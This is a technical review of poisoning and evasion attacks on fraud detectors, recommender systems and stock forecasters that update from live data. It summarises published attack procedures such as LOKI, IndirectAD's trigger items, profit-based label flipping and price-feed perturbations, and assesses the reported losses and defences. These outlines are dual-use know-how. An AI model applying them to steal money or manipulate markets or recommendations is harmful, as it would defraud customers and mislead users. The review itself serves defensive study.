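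The thesis distinguishes transfers within Italy from transfers abroad, which the detectors rated as more suspicious. When a black-box attacker increased both the size and the number of the transfers, losses ranged from €0.49 million to €4.8 million on domestic transfers and from zero to about €0.1 million on foreign transfers.

Some of these sums are implausibly large. The largest white-box loss was €45.5 million, or at least €3 million per victim, far more than most people have in their accounts. It more plausibly measures how much fraud the detector would have accepted than how much a thief could have stolen.

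The update interval mattered much more in some of Ventura's runs than in the 2023 paper. The table compares losses on domestic transfers for the more cautious version of the attack:

| Attacker | How often the attacker started a new round | Loss with weekly retraining, relative to retraining every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | At the bank's own interval | 3.8 to 5.7 times |
| Grey-box | At the bank's own interval | 1.0 to 1.9 times |
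| Black-box | Every week in both cases | 0.8 to 1.2 times |

Weekly retraining clearly helped the attacker only when it also allowed more rounds of theft. An attacker who tries to steal more each round takes more in eight rounds than in four, even from a model that never changes. If the amount stolen rose by half each round, for example, eight rounds would yield about six times as much as four. The black-box attacker operated weekly under both retraining schedules, and in that case the bank's update interval made little difference.

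This suggests that much of the extra loss came from the additional rounds and not from poisoned parameters. However, the three attackers also differ in what they know about the detector, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rounds. It also does not explain why the white-box attacks in the 2023 paper, which followed the bank's interval too, gained so little from weekly retraining against most detectors. The two attacks set their amounts by different rules, which may explain part of the gap.

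The studies also differ on which detectors are safest. In the 2023 paper, the random forest and the active learning system lost the least money to black-box attackers, and the support vector machine was among the worst. In Ventura's black-box runs on domestic transfers, however, the support vector machine lost €0.5 to €0.8 million, while the random forest lost €1.5 to €4.8 million. The two teams used different features and settings, so a bank should not choose a type of model based on either ranking.

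### Can fraudsters add enough transactions to matter?

In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) doubt that poisoning is a serious threat to fraud detection, so they concentrate on evasion. One of them works at Worldline, a payment company. They argue that outsiders generally cannot access the training data, and that a real system processes so many transactions every day that even many fraudsters working together could hardly add enough to affect a model. They give no figures for the claim.

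The simulated attacks support the premise that an attacker controls few of the new records, at most 0.12 percent. With that share, an attacker who shifts each record by d moves a running average by no more than about 0.0012d in the long run. Incremental updating does not raise that limit, but it does allow a short burst to have more effect. The Italian data contain about 2,800 transfers a day, so to supply 15 out of 300 consecutive records, an attacker would have to get 15 thefts past the detector within about two and a half hours.

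Giving rare frauds more weight in training can weaken the poison further. Two of Ventura's detectors, logistic regression and the random forest, gave fraud and legitimate transfers equal total weight. If one transfer in a hundred is a fraud, each record labelled "fraud" then counts about a hundred times as much as one labelled "legitimate". A hundred thefts mislabelled as legitimate therefore have about the same total weight as one correctly labelled fraud. The greater harm to the bank is that it lacks those hundred thefts as examples of fraud.

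But the objection by Lunghi and colleagues applies to the whole bank's data, and a thief may only need to affect a few accounts. The average customer in the newer Italian dataset made about eight transfers in the whole period. An attacker with limited knowledge got about two to four frauds per victim past the detector, and more where the bank never noticed, which is a large part of one account's recent history. Kloft and Laskov derived their limits for an attacker with a small share of the traffic, so those limits offer little protection to a single account.

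Lunghi and colleagues mention features based on account history as a constraint on what a fraudster can do. They are a constraint at first, because the thief has to fit in with the victim's habits. After one theft succeeds, the same features can help the thief, since the stolen transfer now counts as one of those habits.

So the objection seems convincing for the shared parameters of a large bank's model, but much less so for the history of a single account. That history can change without any model update, so updating the model less often would not protect it. Poisoning the shared parameters may be more realistic at a small bank, or for a type of payment that few honest customers make.

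Neither side tested a fraud model that updates incrementally. The incremental attack by Zhan and colleagues succeeded on synthetic data with only two input features, so it doesn't show how a few hundred thefts among millions of real payments would affect such a model.

### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence, which gives the detector examples of disguised fraud before any thief tries one. At each retraining, the bank takes the following steps:

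1. It trains the detector as usual.
2. It picks real, legitimate transfers at random and turns them into artificial frauds. The amount and time stay the same, since a thief can imitate those, but details such as the recipient and the internet connection change.
3. It runs the artificial frauds through the detector and keeps only the ones the detector misses.
4. It puts these into the training data in place of the original transfers, labels them as fraud and trains the detector again.

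The defence requires an initial training set free of disguised fraud. The bank also has to know roughly how such attacks work, though not the details of a particular one.

The table shows how the defence changed the losses, again with retraining every two weeks. A minus sign means that the attacker stole less.

| Detector | Change in loss, limited knowledge | Change in loss, white-box |
|---|---|---|
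| XGBoost | −100% to −98% | −81% to −69% |
| Random forest | −100% to −72% | −76% to −64% |
| Support vector machine | −99.5% to −68% | −84% to −63% |
| Neural network | −92% to −45% | −59% to −18% |
| Logistic regression | −88% to −48% | −71% to −19% |
| Active learning | −71% to +32% | −27% to −20% |

The paper's introduction gives 31.89 percent as the smallest reduction in losses when the attacker has limited knowledge, but its discussion of the results gives the same figure as an increase. The tables show an increase, from €46,622 without the defence to €61,491 with it, when a cautious black-box attacker targeted the active learning system. The smallest actual reduction with limited knowledge was 12.84 percent, also for active learning.

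That was the only increase in the 36 limited-knowledge comparisons, and losses fell in all 18 white-box comparisons. With weekly retraining, losses rose in a few more comparisons for active learning, by up to 38.70 percent. Each figure averages only three runs with randomly chosen victims, so differences of this size for a single detector may be partly due to chance. The reductions for XGBoost are too large and consistent to be explained that way.

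#### More false alarms

The defence increased false alarms by 13.37 to 82.72 percent, depending on the detector. The researchers had limited the increase in advance by choosing settings that at most doubled false alarms.

Without the defence, the detectors wrongly flagged between 4.4 and 9.4 percent of legitimate transfers. At a rate of 5 percent, a bank with 2,800 transfers a day would have about 140 false alarms. The defence would add between 19 and 116 more. Each false alarm takes up an investigator's time and may delay an honest customer's payment. In return, the bank would prevent most of the simulated losses, but only if someone attacked it in this way.

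#### Stopping the first theft

The defence worked mainly by catching the first theft from an account. When attackers had limited knowledge, median detection times fell to between two and five days, and the bank caught a fraud against at least 76 percent of the victims. For XGBoost, that figure was between 96 and 100 percent.

The defence helped less once a first theft had succeeded. In some runs with the support vector machine and the active learning system, the amount stolen grew faster from week to week than it had without the defence, although the total was still lower. Paladini and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the first successful theft had already poisoned the detector. A simpler possible explanation is that a stricter detector stops the attack on most victims early, leaving only the few whose habits make theft easiest to hide. The amount stolen from them could grow quickly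 even if the detector had learned nothing from the earlier thefts.

The white-box attacker, who knew about the defence, still avoided detection completely. The defence reduced the amount this attacker stole because fewer of the planned transfers could pass the detector, but it did not make the detector better at recognising those that did.

Filtering outliers from the training data did not consistently help in the same experiments, because the thefts resembled the victims' ordinary transfers. Artificial frauds avoid this problem by training the detector on features that a thief can't easily copy. But they double the number of training runs, since the bank has to train the detector once to find the frauds it misses and again to learn from them. A bank that updates incrementally could instead mix artificial frauds into each batch of new data, but the experiments did not test this.

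## Recommendation

None of the attacks on realistic fraud detectors involved an incremental update. Such updates are better documented in recommendation, where several large companies have described systems that learn from users within minutes. However, most poisoning experiments on recommenders still train a model from scratch on a fixed dataset.

### From a click to the next recommendation

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a training system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built for its recommenders. The models have two kinds of parameters. Each user and each item has its own vector, a list of numbers learned from that user's or item's records. A neural network, whose weights are the same for everybody, combines the vectors to predict the probability of a click. A model is usually several terabytes in size, and the vectors take up most of that space.

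A click changes the model in these steps:

1. The service puts the user's actions, such as clicks and likes, into one queue and the features of each request into another.
2. A program called the joiner matches each action with the request it belongs to. Some users buy an item days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps older requests on disk.
3. The joiner discards many of the examples in which the user did nothing, since these vastly outnumber the clicks. The service later corrects its predictions for this.
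4. A training program reads the finished examples and updates a training copy of the model.
5. At intervals of minutes, the system copies the vectors that have changed to the model that users meet. It copies the shared weights only once a day, when traffic is low.

These updates are incremental, but ByteDance also trains on stored data, for example after engineers change a model's architecture. The system keeps the interval short by copying only the changed vectors. If 100,000 vectors change in a minute, it sends about 400 megabytes instead of several terabytes.

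#### What a shorter interval gains

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit on seven days of public advertising data from the company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and updated it incrementally over the last two. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen ignored one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent.

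| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Shortening the interval from five hours to one hour gained 0.12 points, while shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes gained only 0.02. The researchers conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but they tested nothing below 30 minutes in this experiment.

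The paper also reports a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Over seven days, online training improved the AUC by 14 to 18 percent compared with batch training. The paper does not give the age of the batch-trained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from updating within minutes and how much from training on data from recent days at all.

#### Production systems since 2022

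Later papers describe the same pattern, sometimes with shorter intervals. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) estimates that copying a complete 200-terabyte model over an ordinary data-centre network takes more than four hours, and cites industry studies in which a five-minute delay measurably hurt performance. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising recommender for live streams at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. The recommender trains continually on small batches from the live logs, and its new parameters are periodically copied to the serving machines. *CS3* (2026) reports a similar deployment that waits before using each record for training. Some wait is hard to avoid, because a service can only label an item "not clicked" after giving the user time to click.

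The shortest update interval is at Meta. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early ranking stage for Instagram Reels, in production since late 2025, that sends new video vectors to the serving model every 15 seconds. 99 percent arrive within about 21 seconds, compared with about five minutes in the older system. These figures count from when the training program processes a record, so they leave out the time between a user's action and training. In a live comparison, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled.

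### What these designs mean for an attacker

These papers describe engineering and not attacks, so the following points are inferences.

An attacker with fake accounts controls the labels that their actions produce. But Monolith's joiner matches each action with a request, so a click probably becomes a training example only if the service has shown the item to that account. To promote an obscure video, the attacker would first have to give the accounts a history that makes the service show them such videos. Liu and colleagues do not say whether clicks from search results or shared links also become training examples.

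Once the clicks count, an attacker may need very few of them to promote a rare item. Suppose a simple model multiplies a user's vector by a video's vector, component by component, sums the results, and turns the sum into a probability as the toy fraud model does. A group of users has the vector (2, 1), and a new video has (−0.5, 0). The score is −1, so the model predicts that 27 percent of the group will click. The attacker's accounts imitate the group and have nearly the same vector. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the users' vectors held fixed, five fake clicks raise the predicted share to 61 percent. After the next copy to the serving model, the video ranks higher for every real user in the group.

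Records from honest users would soon undo this for a popular video, so the attacker's share of that video's records matters more than their share of the platform's traffic.

Monolith also makes an attacker generate more activity, because it gives a user or item its own vector only after the ID has appeared a certain number of times, and removes the vector after a period of inactivity. Liu and colleagues introduced this rule to save memory, and they do not disclose the threshold. If it were 20, an attacker with 500 new accounts would need 10,000 interactions before every account had a vector. Ordinary browsing would presumably count towards that total, and honest viewers would help the promoted item reach its own threshold.

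The shared weights are harder to poison. They change much more slowly than the vectors, according to Liu and colleagues, and reach users only once a day. An attacker promoting one video may see a result within minutes, but spoiling recommendations in general takes far more data and a longer wait.

An attacker who tried to harm a competitor's video by not clicking on it would also have to generate many extra records, because the joiner discards many of the records without a click. If the joiner kept one in ten, the attacker would need ten times as many as if it kept them all.

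In the Instagram system, the model computes most of a video's vector from the video's features, so fake clicks on a single video may have less direct effect. But the model also uses one vector per author for all of that author's videos, so fake clicks on old videos might help a new one from the moment it appears.

### How fake accounts steer recommendations

*PORE* (2023), a paper on recommenders with provable robustness, defines the basic attack. The attacker creates fake users and carefully chooses the ratings they give, so that the system recommends certain items to genuine users or makes worse recommendations overall. Researchers have studied such attacks since the early 2000s, often under the name "shilling".

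Early poisoning attacks on recommenders followed fixed rules. In a random attack, each fake account gives typical scores to randomly chosen items, which makes it look ordinary, and the top score to the promoted item. In a bandwagon attack, the fake accounts also rate popular items that many real users have rated. The recommender then treats the fake accounts as similar to these real users and suggests the promoted item to the real users. Operators can learn to recognise the patterns these rules produce, so newer attacks calculate the fake records for each case.

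*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 48 papers on such attacks and expresses their common problem as two nested optimization problems. The inner problem trains the recommender on all the data, genuine and fake, until its loss is as low as possible. The outer problem adjusts the fake data to improve the result for the attacker. The inner problem amounts to full retraining, so it does not include the current weights, the order of records or the update interval, which distinguish a system like Monolith.

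### Practising on a simulated recommender

*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) attacks recommenders that predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. The attacker does not know what type of model the platform uses or when it will next retrain, but does know every user's full history. *Spattack* (2025), another paper on poisoning recommenders, calls this last assumption often unrealistic.

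The attack, named LOKI, works as follows:

1. The attacker trains several common recommenders on the users' histories and combines their rankings into a simulator of the real one.
2. The attacker sorts the items into groups of similar ones. The promoted items form a group of their own, and so do the items that the targeted users have already chosen.
3. A reinforcement-learning program builds each fake history step by step. It picks a group, and the attacker draws an item from that group at random.
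4. The attacker estimates how much the fake records would raise the scores of the promoted items. The program learns from this estimate which groups to pick.

Retraining a real recommender for every trial would take hours or days, so step 4 uses a formula from statistics, the influence function. For one added record, it gives

change in score ≈ −(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here N is the number of stored records, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the new record, and ∇f is the gradient of the promoted item's score with respect to the parameters. H is the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset, or how fast its gradient changes as the parameters change. For the simple average discussed earlier, H is 1, and the formula gives a shift of 1/N of the distance between the new record and the average, which is nearly exact.

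LOKI's formula estimates the result of full retraining. An incremental update changes the score by about −η∇f · ∇L, which contains neither N nor H. The two expressions can rank records differently, because H⁻¹ shrinks changes in directions where the stored data already constrain the model strongly. An attacker using LOKI on an incrementally updated recommender would therefore have to replace its estimate.

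#### Results on Amazon data

Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked two recommenders using Amazon Beauty, a dataset with 146,031 purchases and reviews by 22,363 users. BPRMF learns a vector for each user and item and ignores the order in which users choose items. FPMC also learns which items tend to follow each other. The attacker wanted to promote 20 items to 20 users. The researchers measured success by the display rate, the share of targeted users whose top ten recommendations included the promoted items.

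With fake accounts equal to 3 percent of the real users and 15 actions per account, the display rate for FPMC reached 0.055. If that is an average over the 20 items, each item reached about one of the 20 users on average. LOKI's display rate was on average more than eight times that of the best simple rule, so the simple rules achieved very little. The gap was larger for FPMC than for BPRMF. According to the researchers, this is because a model that can learn complicated sequences can also learn the fake ones.

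The fake accounts make up about 3 percent of users but contribute 6.4 percent of the records in the poisoned dataset, because each has 15 actions while the average real user had only 6.5. In total, the roughly 671 fake accounts add some 10,000 records.

The test may also have favoured the attacker by including a model of the same type as the target in the simulator. The researchers say they kept the target model hidden, but also that the simulator combined all the methods. Their abstract mentions two datasets and four recommenders, while the body of the paper describes one dataset and two recommenders.

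Later attacks have also used reinforcement learning. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, mention CopyAttack, which selects the histories of real users on one service and copies them to fake accounts on another, so the accounts behave like real people.

### Promoting an item through an easier one

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of fake accounts used in a poisoning attack from 3 percent of users to 0.05 percent. On a platform with a million users, that would be a reduction from 30,000 fake accounts to 500.

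A target item is hard to promote directly to users whose tastes it does not suit. IndirectAD therefore uses a second item, the trigger, which those users accept more readily. The fake accounts interact with both items. Many recommenders treat items as related if the same people choose them, so promoting the trigger also promotes the target item to people who like the trigger.

The attacker first trains a surrogate model on part of the platform's data, then runs one round of optimisation for each candidate trigger and chooses the candidate that becomes easiest to promote relative to where it started. The attacker then fills the fake histories with random items, adds the trigger and the target, and adjusts the histories over 50 rounds to promote both. Searching all 20,679 items in one dataset took 3.4 hours, while searching only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5 percent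 of the effect.

Mao and colleagues attacked three types of recommender. WRMF, which also served as the surrogate, learns user and item vectors. ItemAE and Mult-VAE are neural networks that learn to reconstruct patterns of choices. All three trained on datasets that already contained the fake accounts, so the experiments correspond to full retraining rather than to fine-tuning or incrementally updating an existing model.

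The table gives the hit rate at 0.05 percent, first without an attack and then with IndirectAD. The hit rate is the share of targeted users whose top 20 recommendations included the target item.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 5 | 0 → 0.38% | 0 → 0.10% | 0 → 0.48% |
| Amazon Arts | 4 | 0.013 → 0.029% | 0.017 → 0.021% | 0.076 → 0.168% |
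| Steam (games) | 7 | 0 → 0.83% | 0 → 0.24% | 0 → 0.12% |
| MovieLens (films) | 1 | 5.82 → 6.20% | 5.57 → 5.99% | 7.04 → 7.25% |

The hit rate rose in every case. It is remarkable that five fake accounts could get a book into anyone's recommendations, but few users were shown it. The percentages for Books are consistent with a targeted group of about 1,050 users. If so, five fake accounts got the book recommended to four of them with WRMF, one with ItemAE and five with Mult-VAE, and ten accounts got it recommended to twelve with WRMF.

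The MovieLens gains may be due to chance. The paper lists two sets of results without an attack, one for each attack size. For Mult-VAE, these differ by 0.63 points, three times the gain from the attack. For WRMF, the difference is also larger than the gain.

#### Comparison with an earlier attack

Mao and colleagues compared IndirectAD with an attack by Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), which promotes an item directly. On Books, with 0.05 percent fake accounts, the earlier attack did not get the item recommended to anyone. In a later test on the same dataset, with randomly chosen target users and WRMF, its hit rate was 0.153 percent and that of standard IndirectAD was 0.186 percent, but results varied between runs by more than this difference. A variant in which only 70 percent of the fake accounts contained both items did better, at 0.273 percent. They do not explain why the earlier attack worked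 in this test but not in the first. At this attack size, IndirectAD's advantage seems to depend on the setting, and the attack works better when the targeted users have similar tastes.

#### What a real platform would add

Besides having only a small number of accounts, the attacker would face other obstacles on a real platform. Mao and colleagues list costs for creating accounts and checks for bots, unnatural timing, unusual behaviour and suspicious networks of users. They did not test the attack against all of these together, and they warn against reading the results as evidence about large commercial platforms. They also gave the attacker data from the platform under attack, and expect an attack built on data from elsewhere to transfer less well.

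One of the two detectors tested scores accounts by how often the items in their histories appear together. At the smaller attack size, it separated fake accounts from real ones with an AUC of 0.67 (0.5 is guessing). The other, a published method for finding fake profiles, never exceeded 0.22, so it usually rated fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones. An operator who knew this could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of at least 0.78.

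Work on trigger items has continued with newer recommenders. *AlignPoison* (2026) describes an attack on generative recommenders. The attacker adds synthetic histories to the training data, can query the deployed recommender, and by default picks a popular item as the trigger. TAGR, the Kuaishou system, is also a generative recommender and trains continually.

### What retraining leaves open

A recommender retrained on a stored dataset learns from the fake histories in it every time, while an incrementally updated one learns from them only once. The 0.05 percent figure in IndirectAD therefore can't be applied to a system like Monolith. The attacker might need fewer accounts, because a rare item's vector changes quickly, or more, because the accounts would have to keep producing fake activity.

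Timing could also change how well the trigger works. Suppose fake accounts link an obscure book to a well-known one, and the recommender starts showing the obscure book to fans of the well-known one. If they skip it, the model's updates move its vector away from the well-known book's again within minutes. If enough of them click, their clicks keep the book promoted and the attacker can stop. Neither can happen in experiments that fully retrain the model on a fixed dataset, because nobody reacts to the poisoned recommendations before the experiment ends.

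Some studies include this reaction, but with much simpler learners. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) attacks algorithms that rank a list of items and use the clicks to adjust the order. Its attacks, which manipulate the clicks, worked on both synthetic and real data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved for several such algorithms that an attacker can get the target item chosen in almost every round, with total manipulation that grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

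These results are the closest evidence on incremental updating in recommendation, and they resemble the attack on film recommendations by Zeng, He and colleagues, where well-timed fake ratings were enough because the algorithm stopped showing the competing films. But a ranker that learns the attractiveness of a limited set of items differs greatly from a model with millions of vectors and a shared network, and nobody has shown that so little manipulation would be enough against such a model.

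### Manipulation of live services

Mao and colleagues list two cases in which researchers manipulated live recommenders. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) attacked YouTube, Google and Amazon by making people's browsers send clicks they had not intended. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) attacked sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp with fake "co-visitations", which make it look as though many users viewed two items together.

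Neither unwanted clicks nor the co-visitation attack has to change a trained model. Unwanted clicks can alter one person's history, and so that person's recommendations, while the model's parameters stay the same. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, the co-visitation attack targeted recommenders based on association rules. These recommenders count how often users choose two items together, so fake visits raise the count directly.

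The best-known suspected case outside research concerns TikTok and the Romanian presidential election of November 2024, whose results a court later cancelled. According to Silicon Republic's *EU ramps up TikTok monitoring over Romanian elections*, declassified Romanian intelligence documents alleged that thousands of TikTok and Telegram accounts had promoted the candidate Călin Georgescu. ABC News' *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards* reports that the documents also alleged payments of $381,000 to TikTok influencers. TikTok replied that it had protected its platform's integrity in more than 150 elections.

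The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether the company dealt properly with the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation" of its recommender. Opening proceedings does not prejudge their outcome, as SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* notes. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in 2026.

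Even if the allegations are true, they do not establish online poisoning. Coordinated accounts could have made videos more visible in at least three ways:

- They could have raised the counts of views and likes, which a recommender may use directly as a sign of popularity.
- Paid influencers could have reached their real followers, whose genuine interest the recommender then picked up correctly.
- The fake clicks could have changed the model's parameters, so that it recommended the videos to people it would otherwise have passed over.

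Only the third is model poisoning. To show that it happened, TikTok or an investigator would have to replay the updates without the suspicious accounts, keep the popularity counts the same, and compare the recommendations. No published evidence from the case includes such a comparison. In December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve documents on how its recommender works, but a replay would also need the saved parameters and the stream of user actions. ByteDance owns TikTok, but the Monolith paper names only BytePlus Recommend, a service for business customers, as a product that uses the system, so ownership alone does not show that TikTok uses it.

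## Stock prediction

A price forecaster takes its labels from the market, and an attacker can't produce these as easily as clicks. Tampering with the forecaster's inputs may therefore cause wrong predictions without corrupting its training. Most published attacks on price forecasters work this way and target a model whose parameters stay fixed. Even a paper with "data poisoning" in its title attacks a fixed model.

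### How a forecaster learns from prices

A forecaster's records are made by sliding a window along the market data. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) uses 30 days of Google's share price as the input and the price 14 days later to set the label, "buy" or "sell". *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) deals with much faster trading, and uses 25 minutes of prices and trading volumes to predict whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. Some forecasters also use the orders waiting in the market, or text. The models attacked in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combine a stock's past prices with tweets about it.

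An update then works like this:

1. The firm stores the input behind each forecast.
2. It waits until the market shows the price that the forecast was about, then attaches the label.
3. It retrains the model fully or updates it incrementally.

The label delay equals the forecast horizon, so an attacker can predict it more easily than in fraud detection.

With a 30-day window, each day's price also affects about thirty inputs and helps determine the label of an earlier window. A false price can therefore distort records for weeks, much as an undetected theft continues to affect a customer's average.

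### Three ways into market data

An outsider can trade, publish text or tamper with a data feed:

| Way in | What it changes | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that move the price | Inputs and labels, for every firm | Capital and trading losses | Other traders can reverse the move |
| False or altered text | Inputs of models that read it; labels only if investors react | Very little | The model may never collect the text |
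| A compromised data feed | Inputs, and labels taken from the same feed | A break-in or a dishonest broker | Other feeds still show the true price |

An attacker can lose money even on trades that succeed in moving the price. Suppose an attacker buys 100,000 shares and pushes the price steadily from $100 to $101, paying $100.50 on average. If the price stays there until the attacker sells, the sales push it back to $100, and the attacker breaks even before fees. But if other traders decide the stock is overpriced and bring it back to $100 first, the attacker's sales push it down to $99. The attacker then sells at an average of $99.50 and loses $100,000 to place one false price in the data. Gallagher and colleagues also note that other investors could return the price to a value the attacker does not want.

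Goldblum and colleagues (2020) devised an attack that misleads trading programs by placing orders. Nehemya and colleagues consider it limited to stocks with little trading, because in a busy market the list of waiting orders can change completely before the attacker has finished.

Such trades also carry legal risk. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation and the US Securities Exchange Act prohibit trades intended to mislead other investors about a stock's price. The European regulation also prohibits spreading false information, including in internet posts.

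Text costs almost nothing to publish, but it normally changes only the model's input. It can also change the label if investors believe it. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US stocks lost $136 billion in value within a minute, according to Xie and colleagues. The attack required control of an account that investors trusted. A post from an unknown account would probably leave the price, and therefore the label, unchanged.

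Nehemya and colleagues consider three attackers who could compromise a data feed: a hacker who intercepts the data on its way to one trading program, a broker who deliberately sends false data, and a hacker who alters a broker's data without the broker noticing. The last two reach all the broker's customers. None of the three has to buy any shares. A firm could detect an attack by comparing several brokers' feeds, but it would have to pay for each one. Honest feeds also disagree at times because of errors and delays, so a small alteration might look like an ordinary mismatch.

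### Labels flipped by profit

Gallagher and colleagues tested the most direct form of poisoning, which is to change the stored labels. They trained a small neural network on Google's daily prices from 2006 to 2014 and tested it on prices up to 2018. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a model on the correct data.
2. Simulate trading on every window in the training data and calculate the profit.
3. Take the 10 percent of windows with the worst results and swap their labels, "buy" for "sell" and the reverse.
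4. Train a new model from scratch on the altered data.

The attacker swaps the labels of the windows where the simulated trades lost the most money, so the new model learns to treat those trades as profitable.

In simulated trading on the test data, the clean model made $2,748 and the poisoned model lost $915. The share of correct forecasts fell only slightly, probably because the attack concentrated on the forecasts where errors lost the most money.

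Zeng and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that flipping 10 percent of the labels increased losses by more than 130 percent. This figure seems to describe the fall in profit, which was $3,663, or 133 percent of the clean model's profit. The loss that the network minimises in training rose by 119 percent on the test data, from 2.65 to 5.8.

It is uncertain how much of this the flipped labels caused, because the researchers compared only one clean model with one poisoned model. Another clean model, trained for the paper's other experiments, had a loss of 4.95, which is closer to the poisoned model's 5.8 than to the first clean model's 2.65. The researchers attribute the gap between the two clean models to retraining from new random starting weights. They also report no test with randomly chosen flips, so the benefit of selecting windows by profit is unknown. In an experiment by Kure and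 colleagues (2025) that the survey describes, randomly flipping 5 percent of the labels in insurance data cut the share of frauds detected from 88 to 47 percent.

The attacker in this study fully knows the model and can edit the firm's stored data. Gallagher and colleagues justify this assumption by citing malicious employees and network break-ins. They consider label flipping much cheaper than attacks that have to move the market price.

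An outside trader would have to produce the wrong labels by trading, which is especially hard when windows are selected by profit. The mistakes that lose the most money tend to come before large price moves, so the trader would have to cancel a large move to change the label. Labels that depend on a tiny move cost less to reverse, but they matter least for profit. With incremental updates, the attacker would also have to find suitable windows among the newest records, while this attack could choose from years of stored data.

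### Altered inputs to an autoregressive forecaster

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, studied a simpler type of forecaster. An autoregressive model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last d values:

x(t) = θ₁x(t−1) + θ₂x(t−2) + … + θ_d x(t−d)

To look further ahead, it treats its own forecasts as if they were real values. In the paper's example, the model uses two past values with weights of 0.5 and −0.6. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, it forecasts:

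- Wednesday: 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4
- Thursday: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −1
- Friday: 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.74

If an attacker raises Tuesday's value by 0.1, the forecast for Wednesday rises by 0.05, while those for Thursday and Friday fall by 0.035 and 0.0475. Because one alteration can push different days in opposite directions, an attacker who wants a particular series of forecasts should choose all the alterations together. Alfeld and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises the distance between the altered and desired forecasts, plus the effort of altering the data, while staying within a budget. With squared distances and simple budgets, standard software can find the best solution.

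The budget can limit the change made each day or the total change. One example is a natural gas trader who uses stored gas to inflate the past values that others feed into their models. Another is a paper mill that changes its electricity use to mislead someone who forecasts demand.

The attacker knows the model and sees all the past values before altering any of them. The weights are easier to find out here than with a neural network. In the example, anyone who knows the three forecasts, Tuesday's value and the number of past values the model uses can calculate both weights exactly.

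In a test on real data, the researchers fitted a model that uses five past values to US natural gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike by 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Each could only raise past values, by at most 0.1 in total. The first attacker came close to the target on both days. The second largely achieved the later dip but did less well on the earlier one, because achieving it would have required lowering some past values. Zeng and colleagues give the 0.1 limit as 10 percent, but it is an amount in the units of the price.

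The survey also places this attack in the training stage, but the model's weights never change, so it is evasion by the test that Barreno and colleagues proposed. Alfeld and colleagues left the harder case, where the attacker must choose each alteration before seeing the next value, for later work. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) studies an attack that unfolds over time, using the same kind of repeated planning that Zhang and colleagues used for fully online poisoning. The attacker changes the process behind the data to steer later forecasts while altering it as little as possible, and one version of the attack works without knowing the model in advance.

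### Small changes that fool a fixed model

An attacker who tampers with live prices can't calculate the best alteration before the market moves. Nehemya and colleagues solved this by preparing a single pattern of small changes in advance and adding it to whatever prices arrived. They designed the patterns on 120 samples from three days in January 2018 and tested them on the following six weeks. The targets were three neural networks that predicted the next five minutes correctly about two-thirds of the time.

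The pattern changed prices by about 0.02 percent, or a few cents on a $141 share. On average, it made the networks predict a rise more than 92 percent of the time, although the test data contained as many falls as rises. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

A pattern designed for one network also fooled the other two, at rates of 93 to 95 percent for the two stocks tested. The researchers think this happened because the networks were trained on the same data and shared the code that prepares the inputs. A forecaster that a competitor built independently might be harder to fool.

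The attack generally weakened over the six weeks, although the networks did not change. It was least effective in a week of sharp market falls in February, when the attacker was trying to make the networks predict rises. An attacker would probably have to renew the pattern regularly, and perhaps more often against a model that keeps updating.

Xie and colleagues attacked through text. Their attacker can't edit other people's tweets but can quote one with a word changed. In one example, replacing "filled" with "exercised" in a tweet about the mining company BHP changed the forecast from a rise to a fall. The researchers used data on 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016 and attacked only forecasts that had been correct. The table shows how many of them one added tweet reversed:

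| Model | Random change | Calculated change |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 11.8–16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 14.1–16.4% |
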